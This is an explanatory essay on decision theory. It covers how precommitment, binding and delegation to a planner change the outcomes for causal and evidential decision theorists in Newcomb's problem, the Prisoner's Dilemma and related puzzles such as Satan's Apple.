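# Precommitment and delegation to a planner in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

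## What are the two problems, and what does it mean to fix a choice in advance?

Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are decision problems that philosophers and game theorists have argued over for more than half a century. In both, a person who reasons well at the moment of choice can end up worse off than one who fixed the choice earlier through a plan, a contract or a machine. Precommitment means fixing a later choice in advance, and delegation means handing the choice to someone or something else. Neither changes the payoff for each outcome, so it isn't obvious why either should help.

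### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick asks the reader to imagine a predictor, a being "in whose power to predict your choices you have enormous confidence". An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor has already predicted the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

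| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that it pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. But nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who follows the dominance argument leaves with $1,000.

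Dominance arguments sometimes go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He mistakenly treats passing as a settled fact when studying makes it more likely. Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, raise a related worry by relabelling the columns of Newcomb's table "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates. With a predictor who is right 90 percent of the time, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

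So the argument depends on how one divides up the states, and it needs a reason for preferring one division. The usual reason is that the states should describe things the act cannot causally influence. The contents of the opaque box meet this condition, but the correctness of the forecast does not, since an agent who faces a full box makes the predictor wrong by taking both boxes.

### Two rules for choosing

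Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that gives the best expectation once one conditions on having done it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose effects one expects to be best. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both as one formula with a blank in it: add up the value of every possible outcome, each weighted by its probability "given" the act. The rules differ over what "given" means. For an act A, states S and a utility u for each combination:

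EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A and S)

P(S | A) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability of S on learning that A happens. P(A > S) is the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A. Robert Stalnaker proposed this use of conditionals in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print. When the act A doesn't influence the state S, P(A > S) equals P(S).

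Now let q be the probability that the predictor is right, whichever act the agent chooses. EDT gives:

V(one-box) = 1,000,000q

V(two-box) = 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy q is above 0.5005, only a twentieth of a percentage point better than a coin flip. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses the example of 75 percent accuracy, at which one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000.

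Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Under CDT, the act cannot change p, so one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The accuracy q does not affect this comparison, so an agent who follows CDT two-boxes at every q, including q = 1.

That last result strikes many people as absurd, but ignoring the correlation looks sensible in a case of Nozick's that Schmidtz and Wright retell. Joe knows that his father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who didn't. The disease is correlated with a genetic tendency toward academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but choosing athletics would be evidence that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild to pick a career on that basis, because nothing Joe does now can change who his father is. Two-boxers likewise think that their choice can't change what is in the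 opaque box.

David Lewis, a two-boxer, titled his paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* after a well-known retort from one-boxers. He answered that two-boxers never had the option of a million, since the box was already empty when they chose, and that the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. He did not think this answer should move a committed one-boxer, though, and called the dispute a standoff.

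### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the accomplice, not the prosecutor), and confessing counts as defecting. The numbers below give the row player's payoff first, and higher is better.

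| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

These are the standard payoffs from here on. Defection dominates because it yields 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a defector, a gain of 1 either way. The same is true for the other player, so if both follow this argument, each gets 0 when they could have had 2 by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

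Suppose a player thinks the other will make the same move as she does with probability s, whichever move she makes. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 2s − (1 − s) = 3s − 1 and defecting is worth 3(1 − s) = 3 − 3s, so she cooperates when s is above 2/3. Under CDT, if p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3p − 1 and defecting is worth 3p, so she defects whatever p is. EDT recommends cooperation only because the players are assumed to be alike. If her own move is no evidence of what a stranger will do, the stranger cooperates with probability p whichever move she makes, and she defects under EDT as well.

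### Why Lewis thought they were one problem

The two calculations have the same structure, and Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is because the dilemma is itself a Newcomb problem. He retold the dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his own thousand. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether he gets the million.

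Newcomb's problem shares every condition except the last. In Newcomb's problem, the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicted that he would not take his thousand. Lewis removes this difference in stages. He first argues that the prediction can be made before, during or even after the choice, as long as the agent cannot influence it. Nobody has to actually make a prediction either, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome could warrant one. The best such process is simulation, which means building a replica of the agent, putting it in a replica of his predicament and watching what it does. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

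He is probably a poor replica, but he does not have to be a good one. Lewis lets r stand for the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, and shows that the two conceptions of rationality part ways once the average estimated reliability of the process exceeds (1 + r)/2. In dollars that is the 0.5005 found above. The standard payoffs fit the same formula. The other player's cooperation is worth 3 to her whatever she does, and her own defection is worth 1, so r is 1/3 and the threshold is 2/3. (Put 3 for the million and 1 for the thousand in Lewis's table, subtract 1 from every entry, and the standard payoffs appear.)

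The threshold also limits the claim, because when the players are too unlike each other, or the temptation is large compared with the gain from the other's cooperation, EDT and CDT both recommend defection and the puzzle disappears. Lewis was willing to call even that case a version of Newcomb's problem, though he admitted it was a "non-problem". José Luis Bermúdez denies that the two problems are the same at all, arguing that a prisoner must reason about another person who is also choosing strategically, while the agent in Newcomb's problem reasons about a fixed state of the world.

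Lewis's argument shows which features of the story can change without changing the choice itself, so it is useful for questions about planning even to someone who sides with Bermúdez. But the other prisoner has his own payoffs and might also have a planner, perhaps an identical one, while the predictor in the usual version of Newcomb's problem has no payoffs or planner.

### Who acts when

Advance planning adds two roles. The planner, who may be an earlier self, a programmer or a third party, fixes a choice, or a rule for choosing, before it is time to act. The delegate is the person, program or later self that carries out what the planner fixed. In the simplest arrangement, the planner acts first, then the predictor or the other player observes something about what the planner did, and then the delegate acts.

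In Newcomb's problem, the observation occurs when the predictor gathers the information it relies on. Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, argues that the agent should commit to one-boxing before that point, while they can still influence whether the million goes into the box, but that two-boxing is the rational option afterwards. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, regards the advice to commit early as uncontroversial for an agent who knows what is coming and is able to commit. Two-boxers object that the act comes too late to affect the forecast, but this objection does not apply to a plan made early enough.

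The prediction can also come before the planner's choice. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor who works from the agent's DNA at birth. A planner who arrives after the birth is in the same position as the agent in front of the boxes, because the prediction is already settled, so by CDT the planner too should want two-boxing. They contrast this with an evidential standard, on which the ex ante optimal policy is still to one-box. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation that may arise, and the ex ante optimal policy is the one that looks best before the agent learns its situation. Advice to "decide beforehand" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which event the decision must precede.

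If the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma observes nothing, a planner who fixes cooperation only fixes the dominated move. The other player may instead see the move itself, as in David Hume's example of two farmers. One has corn that is ripe today, the other has corn that will be ripe tomorrow, and each loses a harvest because neither trusts the other to return a day's help. With the standard payoffs, the farmer who must help first expects no help back, so he compares −1 for helping with 0 for not helping, and stays at home. If his neighbour's planner could fix the rule "do whatever he did" and show it to him before he decided, he would compare 2 with 0 and help. He has to see the rule beforehand, because a rule adopted in secret would not change what he expects.

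### Four ways to fix a choice

An intention is the weakest way to fix a choice in advance. It changes neither the options nor the payoffs, so an agent who planned to one-box can still gain $1,000 by changing her mind when the boxes arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the Prisoner's Dilemma questions why the other player should expect anyone to carry out an intention when there is a benefit in ignoring it. A settled disposition to one-box is an attempt at something stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal decision theorists can accept that cultivating this disposition is rational even though the act it leads to, still freely chosen, is not. Meacham sees a difficulty in relying on this sort of resolve. An agent who always acts as standard decision theory requires cannot carry out a plan that violates it, however much willpower she has, because she would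 then stop being that kind of agent.

A penalty leaves both options open but changes their payoffs. Suppose the agent signs a contract to forfeit $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Two-boxing now pays $999,000 or −$1,000, compared with $1,000,000 or $0 for one-boxing, so one-boxing dominates. If the plan works, she never pays the fine. Any fine above $1,000 would have the same effect, as would any fine above 1 for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The delegate still deliberates and chooses, but EDT and CDT now recommend the same choice.

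Binding, in the strict sense, fixes the later act so that the later self cannot do otherwise. Schwarz compares the later self to an automaton that executes the plan without deciding anything. On his view, a rational agent could therefore end up one-boxing without ever having rationally decided, at the boxes, to one-box. Meacham models binding as an extra option earlier in the decision tree that leads directly to the outcome a given plan would have reached. Whether an agent can bind herself therefore depends on her circumstances, not her strength of character. This is also why philosophers dispute whether an agent with such an option still faces the original problem.

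The remaining way is to have a program or another agent choose instead. A human agent has his own interests, so the planner has to consider what the agent will want to do when the time comes. A program has no such interests, and it can respond to facts that the planner did not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by the philosopher Peter Danielson that treats players in the Prisoner's Dilemma as programs that may read and run one another's code. A planner can then make cooperation depend on what the other program would do. Such rules are harder to write than they look. If a program that copies its opponent's move plays one that does the opposite of its opponent's move, the two may loop forever without making a move.

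## When does a planner do better in Newcomb's problem, and what must it assume?

### Committing before the prediction

Suppose a planner acts in the morning. At noon, the predictor studies the agent and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The delegate chooses in the evening. The planner can fix that choice as either one-boxing or two-boxing, and the predictor forecasts it correctly with probability q in either case.

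A plan to one-box yields the million when the predictor is right, so it is worth $1,000,000q. A plan to two-box yields $1,000 for certain, and the million as well when the predictor is wrong, so it is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − q). The gain from planning to one-box is the difference:

Gain = (2q − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time (q = 0.99), the plan to one-box is worth $990,000 and the plan to two-box $11,000, a gain of $979,000. At q = 0.75, the gain is still $499,000. It falls to zero at q = 0.5005, which is also EDT's threshold for the choice itself.

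CDT and EDT agree about this plan, although they disagree about the choice in the evening. In the morning the box is still empty, and the plan is one of the causes of what the predictor finds at noon. Fixing one-boxing raises the probability of the million from 1 − q to q, an increase of 2q − 1. This factor in the formula ranges from 0 for a predictor who guesses to 1 for one who never errs. The $1,000 from the dominance argument is the small term at the end of the formula.

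A CDT agent would therefore pay almost $979,000 for a device that stopped her from taking both boxes. She can foresee that without it she will reason as CDT requires and take both, and that the predictor will very likely expect this. Her expected payoff is $11,000 without the device and $990,000 with it. She needs the device because, as a consistent follower of CDT, she can't count on herself to leave the transparent box alone. Taking that box gains her $1,000 in the evening, but having the option costs her nearly a million because the predictor reacts to the fact that she would use it. An EDT agent expects to one-box anyway, so she has no reason to pay.

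The commitment device also has to last until the agent chooses. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a CDT agent who pays an assistant to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot her if she takes the transparent box. Later, someone unexpectedly offers to send the assistant away for $100. She accepts, even if she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, because the assistant is now only keeping her from the $1,000 in the transparent box. A commitment she can pay to undo is worth little against a good predictor, who will also predict that she undoes it.

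Yudkowsky counts this reversal against CDT. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), itself critical of CDT, reports that most decision theorists do not find the objection compelling. A causal decision theorist can reply that the two verdicts differ because a commitment affects what goes into the box only if it is made before the predictor's scan. EDT's verdict also reverses in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Before she sees the contents, an EDT agent would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, because the commitment is evidence that the million is there. Once she has seen them, her choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so she takes both.

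### When the prediction comes first

Suppose the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, as in the example from Cooper and colleagues, and the planner arrives twenty years later. Under CDT, the planner can no more affect the prediction than the agent at the boxes can, so committing the agent to one-boxing loses $1,000. A CDT planner would refuse a free contract to one-box and would pay up to $1,000 to get out of one. To gain anything by CDT's standard, someone would have to plan before the birth, for instance by choosing the genes.

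An EDT planner does commit. If the predictor can tell from DNA what the agent will do at the boxes, then an agent who finds herself planning to one-box has evidence that she carries the DNA of a one-boxer. At 99 percent accuracy, planning to one-box has an expected value of $990,000 and planning to two-box has one of $11,000, as before. She doesn't believe that her plan changes her genes. A two-boxer will object that she is acting as Joe would if he chose his career for the news it brought about his father, and the calculation doesn't settle that dispute. Meacham uses early predictions to argue against CDT, since they leave a CDT agent no useful moment to bind herself.

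The evidential case for committing is weaker if the planner is somebody else. Suppose a stranger, whose arrival nobody could have read from the agent's genes, forces her to one-box. The predictor's record covers people who chose for themselves, so its accuracy q need not hold for agents whom an outsider has bound. The stranger's decision is little or no evidence about her DNA, and therefore about what is in the box, so an EDT planner in the stranger's place would see the same $1,000 loss as a CDT planner.

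### When the planner does not know the timing

A planner will often be unsure whether the predictor has already done its work. Let t be the probability that the prediction is still to come. A CDT planner who fixes one-boxing gives up $1,000 in either case, and moves the prediction only if it is still to come:

CDT gain = t(2q − 1) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

At q = 0.99 this is positive when t exceeds 1,000/980,000, or about 0.001. A CDT planner who thinks there is one chance in 500 that the predictor hasn't acted yet expects to gain $960 by committing. The threshold is higher for less accurate predictors, but still low. It is 0.002 when the predictor is right 75 percent of the time, and 0.05 when it is right 51 percent of the time. So CDT and EDT planners disagree about early predictions only when the CDT planner is almost certain that the predictor has already acted. For an EDT planner t doesn't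 matter, provided her plan is equally good evidence about a past prediction and a future one.

The formula assumes a simple plan, with the same instruction in both cases. A CDT planner would do slightly better with a conditional plan, under which the delegate one-boxes if the predictor gathered its information after the plan was made and two-boxes if it did so before. The conditional plan gains an extra $1,000 in the second case, so it is worth (1 − t) × $1,000 more than the simple plan, or $500 when t is one half. But the delegate has to find out when the predictor gathered its information. If the delegate can't, the planner has to fall back on the simple plan and the threshold for t.

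### What a CDT agent would turn itself into

A program might not need a contract, because it could rewrite its own decision rule. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that has always followed CDT and gains the power to edit its own code at 7 a.m. At 9 a.m. a predictor will use an earlier scan of the agent to forecast what it does in Newcomb's problem. If the scan is from 8 a.m., the edit can influence the forecast, so a CDT agent should make itself a one-boxer for that case. If the scan is from 6 a.m., the edit comes too late to influence the forecast, so the agent should make itself a two-boxer for that case. This holds even if the predictor can foresee from the 6 a.m. scan exactly how the agent will edit its code.

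The resulting rule is often called "Son-of-CDT". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines it without using the name. At time t, a CDT agent would change itself so that it always does what would have been best by the causal reasoning available at t. The changed agent does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t and as badly as before in those that began earlier. According to *Son of CDT*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, the agent's successors inherit this cut-off. If the new agent builds agents of its own, they will all care whether the predictor's knowledge derives from the moment when the original CDT agent wrote its first successor.

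Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the cut-off with a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. A CDT program can rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and the copies play each other at time 4. A rewrite at time 1 will pass to both players. In their version of the game, each player gets 1 for mutual defection instead of 0, so the program expects 2 if it makes itself a cooperator and 1 if it stays as it is, and it rewrites itself. If it misses that chance, each copy at time 3 treats the other as separate and unaffected by its own rewrite. Each copy then prefers to remain a defector, although its preferences and the facts about the game haven't changed since time 1, and the two copies are identical and will act the same way.

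Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent's wish to rewrite itself counts against CDT as an account of rational choice. He prefers logical decision theory, a family of rules under which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision procedure everywhere that output has an effect, including in a predictor's forecast. An agent that follows such a rule doesn't need to bind its later self, so one theory covers both planning and acting. He argues that a defender of CDT needs one theory of rational choice and a second, more complicated theory of the rule that a rational agent would install in its future self. He concedes that this consistency isn't enough to justify a theory. The rule "choose the first option in alphabetical order" also recommends itself, since "Alphabetical Decision Theory" comes before "Causal Decision Theory."

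The argument is strongest against anyone who hopes that a CDT agent will repair itself. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call Retro Blackmail. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original source code and can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the program will pay. Before the researcher decides, the program can rewrite itself to refuse. If the researcher could work out from the original code that the program would do this, there would be no blackmail. But the program, following CDT, assumes it can't influence what the researcher deduces from the old code. If the researcher deduces that it will refuse, there will be no blackmail and the rewrite is pointless. If the researcher deduces that it will pay, the virus will be released,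 and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the program leaves itself open to blackmail, and Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it might pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite that would have protected it.

This also limits what Yudkowsky can conclude from self-modification alone. A CDT agent that rewrites itself adopts something like logical decision theory for the future but keeps CDT for the past. And its wish to be different doesn't show that two-boxing is a mistake when the boxes arrive. Yudkowsky quotes a reply by James Joyce, a defender of CDT, in which Rachel, a two-boxer, admits that she would be better off as the type of person who refuses the $1,000. She explains that she wishes for the options such people get, and that she can do so without thinking she should refuse the money now. Yudkowsky answers that she is stuck with her type only because she chooses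 as if she were.

How a CDT agent would modify itself also depends on what it expects others to reward. Yudkowsky describes a predictor who pays a million dollars only to agents who one-box because they pick options alphabetically. He calls this problem unfair because the payoff depends on the agent's reasoning and not only on what it does. A CDT agent who expected to meet this predictor would still have a causal reason to start choosing alphabetically beforehand.

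In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, a case that depends only on behaviour, a demon puts the million in the opaque box if she expects the agent to two-box in the *original* Newcomb's problem, and leaves it empty if she expects one-boxing there. Everyone should take both boxes from this demon, but a committed one-boxer will probably get $1,000 and a committed two-boxer $1,001,000. At 99 percent accuracy, a commitment to one-box in the original problem gains $979,000 on average if the agent meets the original predictor and loses $980,000 on average if she meets the demon. If the agent doesn't know which she will meet, committing gains money on average only if the original problem is the likelier of the two. A reader of Schwarz's post replied that it plainly is, because people reward those they judge trustworthy all the time and hardly anyone rewards the opposite. That may well be right, but it is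 an empirical claim that the planner has to assume.

### A contract with a price

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider an agent who can pay $300,000, before choosing between the boxes, to sign a contract that fines her $2,000 if she two-boxes. The fine makes one-boxing the better act once she faces the boxes. In their calculation, the predictor acts after the signing and is certain to predict one-boxing if she has signed. If she hasn't, her prior gives the box an even chance of being full, and the prediction matches her choice 99 percent of the time.

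Causal and evidential decision theory can be extended to a series of choices in three ways. Sequential causal decision theory evaluates each act by its effects. Action-evidential theory conditions on the next act only, and policy-evidential theory conditions on the next act together with everything the agent would do later. The table gives the value of each plan.

| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
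|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, then one-box | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, then two-box | $699,000 | $699,000 | $699,000 |
| Refuse, then one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, then two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both kinds of evidential agent refuse the contract, since they would one-box without it. The causal agent pays $300,000 to sign, then one-boxes and ends up with $700,000. If the prediction came before the signing, she would refuse too, because the contract could then only cost her money.

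There is more than one way to model a CDT planner. The $501,000 in the causal column comes from even odds that the opaque box is full, which the agent does not revise even though she can foresee that she will two-box. On these numbers she would pay at most $499,000 for the contract. The CDT agent in the morning plan instead forecast her own two-boxing, inferred that the predictor would forecast it too, and valued the open choice at only $11,000. Both agents would sign at $300,000, but only the morning-plan agent would sign at $600,000. So the claim that a CDT agent would pay nearly the whole gain assumes that she uses her later choice as evidence when she plans, even though she will not do so when she makes it.

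The two evidential theories agree about the contract but can disagree elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half of all agents have it, and they lose 10 units of utility unless they pay a doctor 4 units to remove it. An agent who skips the doctor may meet a kitten, and petting it is worth 1 unit. Infected agents pet a kitten 80 percent of the time and healthy ones 20 percent, so both theories advise against petting. The policy-evidential agent considers at the outset that she would not pet a kitten if she met one. This lowers her estimate of infection from 50 percent to about 35 percent and her expected loss from skipping the doctor to about 3.5 units, so she skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent draws no conclusion from how she would treat a kitten until one appears. She puts the expected loss at about 4.3 units, so she goes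 to the doctor.

Here updating on the whole policy looks like a mistake, because a resolution about kittens does not cure anyone. In another of their examples, it makes a plan attractive. The agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Under the policy-evidential theory, a plan to look and then one-box whatever is there is worth $990,000, because being that kind of agent is evidence of a full box. Under the action-evidential theory, the same plan is worth $500,000, because looking is not evidence of what the box contains, and neither is taking one box after she has looked. Without binding themselves to the plan, both agents would two-box after looking, so both avoid looking. Only the policy-evidential agent would see any value in binding herself.

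CDT does not need this distinction. Everitt and colleagues prove that it gives the same forecasts whether one intervenes on the next act or on the whole policy, because under CDT an agent's acts are never evidence about the hidden state of the world.

### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

In the cases so far, a CDT agent pays for a commitment in order to influence a predictor. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which the agent pays for a commitment after the prediction is made, when nothing can influence it. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

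Whatever she predicted, at least one of the boxes contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box contains the money must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of one half or more. Under CDT, the expected profit from buying that box is at least $0.50, which is half of $3, minus the $1 price. But whichever box he buys is empty three times out of four, so he loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent takes this into account and buys nothing.

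Now suppose the seller made her prediction on Sunday, the sale is on Tuesday, and on Monday she offers to cancel it for $0.20. On Monday the CDT buyer forecasts Tuesday's purchase as he would any other event. He knows that he will buy a box and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He loses money for certain, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer cannot bind himself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday. If he could do so for free, he would, and he would keep his twenty cents. He pays to protect himself from his own reasoning on Tuesday. He would pay even if he followed EDT on Monday, as long as he knew that he would follow CDT the next day. His wife would pay too, if they shared a bank account and she had to decide on Monday for both of them. A planner who cannot replace or bind a bad delegate can be right to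 pay to keep the delegate from making the decision.

This case is harder for CDT than Newcomb's problem, where a causal decision theorist could explain the change of mind by the scan that happened in between. Here, nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that changes what the buyer can influence, so the change of mind comes only from CDT treating a present choice differently from a future one.

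The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict him so well. If she is right 55 percent of the time about which box he will take, she can put $2.10 in the other one. He still sees at least an even chance of $2.10 for his dollar, and she pays out about $0.95 on average. A better defense would be for the buyer to choose his box by tossing an unpredictable coin, which would make him money on average from the original offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT never gives him a strict preference for tossing the coin, and that a seller who could see him toss it could empty both boxes in response. They also consider changing CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have chosen on Monday. This is one of several rules that imitate a planner. It saves the twenty cents, but it doesn't help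 a buyer who meets the seller only on Tuesday.

### What the planner must assume

A planner who fixes one-boxing in Newcomb's problem relies on several assumptions, and the gain can shrink or disappear if any of them fails.

- The prediction depends on the plan. If the plan raises the probability of the million by an amount D, the gain is D × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so D must be greater than 0.001. A CDT planner counts only the part of D that the plan causes. An EDT planner also counts what the plan reveals about a prediction already made.

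- The delegate will comply. Suppose the delegate one-boxes as planned with probability c and otherwise two-boxes, and the predictor foresees which it will be with 99 percent accuracy. The expected gain falls to c × $979,000, while the planner pays the full price of the commitment either way. At a price of $300,000, the delegate has to comply at least 31 percent of the time for the planner to break even.

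- The predictor can detect the plan. If it notices the plan with probability d and otherwise forecasts as though there were none, d enters the CDT gain just as t did, and a perfectly secret plan to one-box simply loses $1,000. The predictor must also be able to tell whether the delegate will comply. If it could read the contract but not the delegate, the best plan would be one that the delegate secretly broke.

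- The planner knows enough about the situation, but not too much. It needs some idea of when the predictor gathers its information, and of whether the agent is more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor or someone like Schwarz's demon. It must not already know what is in the box. A planner who has seen the million there loses $1,000 by fixing one-boxing, under EDT as well as CDT.

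## Is the problem with a planner still the same problem?

A planner who acts early enough can earn a CDT agent almost a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers disagree about what this shows about CDT. If an agent does badly only because she had no way to bind herself, her circumstances might be at fault rather than the rule she follows. But she still needs advice when she has no planner, and one might judge the rule by that advice.

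### Satan's Apple

The argument for blaming the circumstances comes from Satan's Apple, a puzzle without a predictor in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within an hour. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, and losing Eden is worth −10.

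Eve is better off by 1/2 if she takes the first piece, whatever she does with the others. If she is going to take infinitely many of them, she will lose Eden anyway, and if she is going to take only finitely many, one more will not make her lose it. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing every piece would have given her 0, and taking only the first ten would have given her about 0.999.

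This reasoning assumes that her choice about one piece doesn't influence her other choices and, for EDT, that it isn't evidence about them either. An ordinary resolution to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she would then have the same reason as before to take one more. She would be safe if she could bind herself to stop, but the binding would have to be extremely reliable, as Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

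Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an Eve who can't bind herself is rational at every step. They deny that her choices are irrational as a series, because she faces only one choice at a time and a rule about whole series would not motivate her at any of them. They compare her to an infinite team of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others decide, so the best he can do for Eve is recommend piece 37. They write that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

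Meacham generalized this into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He checked with the idea's originators that he had understood them.

His definition of binding uses a decision tree, with a node for each choice the agent might face. A comprehensive strategy says what to do in every possible decision problem. At every node, Meacham adds one binding act for each comprehensive strategy, and this act takes the agent straight to the outcome she would have reached by following that strategy. An agent can bind herself if her tree contains all these extra acts. When Satan offers Eve the first piece, she could then jump directly to the outcome in which she has eaten exactly a million pieces. Both CDT and EDT would permit this. (Neither can require it, because a million and one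 would be slightly better, and so on without end.)

The new acts appear only at nodes where the agent already had a choice. They do not give her any choices before she was born, and this matters for CDT.

### "Why ain'cha rich?" with and without binding

The "why ain'cha rich?" argument is that we have a reason to prefer one rule to another if people who follow the first can expect to end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, it favours EDT. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a recent defence of CDT, Neal (2026) quotes a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price that appeals to the better average return from one-boxing. Neal points out that their argument would apply equally well to a predictor who is right 51 percent of the time.

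Lewis answered that the predictor reserves the riches for the irrational. Meacham accepts that a causal decision theorist can consistently say this, but he doesn't think it will persuade anyone else. An evidential decision theorist will say that an act predictably rewarded in advance is the rational act. A more ambitious way to defend CDT is to look for cases in which EDT agents end up poor too. The Binding Principle affects the two such cases that Meacham discusses.

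Allan Gibbard and William Harper proposed the version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent who sees the contents takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. The predictor expects this, so both agents usually find $1,000 in one box and nothing in the other. An agent who would leave the $1,000 no matter what she saw would usually find the million.

If the agent can see what is in the boxes, her choice can depend on what the predictor did, which complicates the prediction. An agent who takes both boxes if the million is there and only the empty box if it isn't would make any prediction wrong, so Meacham excludes her from the game. An agent who does the reverse would make any prediction right, and Meacham assumes that the predictor then saves money by leaving the box empty. But this second plan does very well in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal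 Graphs* (2023), where an agent of either kind expects $990,010 if she binds herself to one-box on seeing the million and $11,000 if she doesn't. Those figures fit a predictor who forecasts what she would do with a full box and is right 99 percent of the time. The bound agent then gets the million 99 times out of 100, and otherwise sees an empty box and takes the $1,000. A planner therefore needs to know exactly what the predictor is trying to forecast.

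An EDT agent who can bind herself to one-boxing does so before she looks, and usually gets the million. She ends up poor only if she can't bind herself, so by the Binding Principle the case does not count against EDT.

Frank Arntzenius later published the other case. The Yankees and the Red Sox are to play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent places each bet, an infallible predictor tells her whether she will win it. Without the predictor, a bet on the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox has an expected value of −$0.70.

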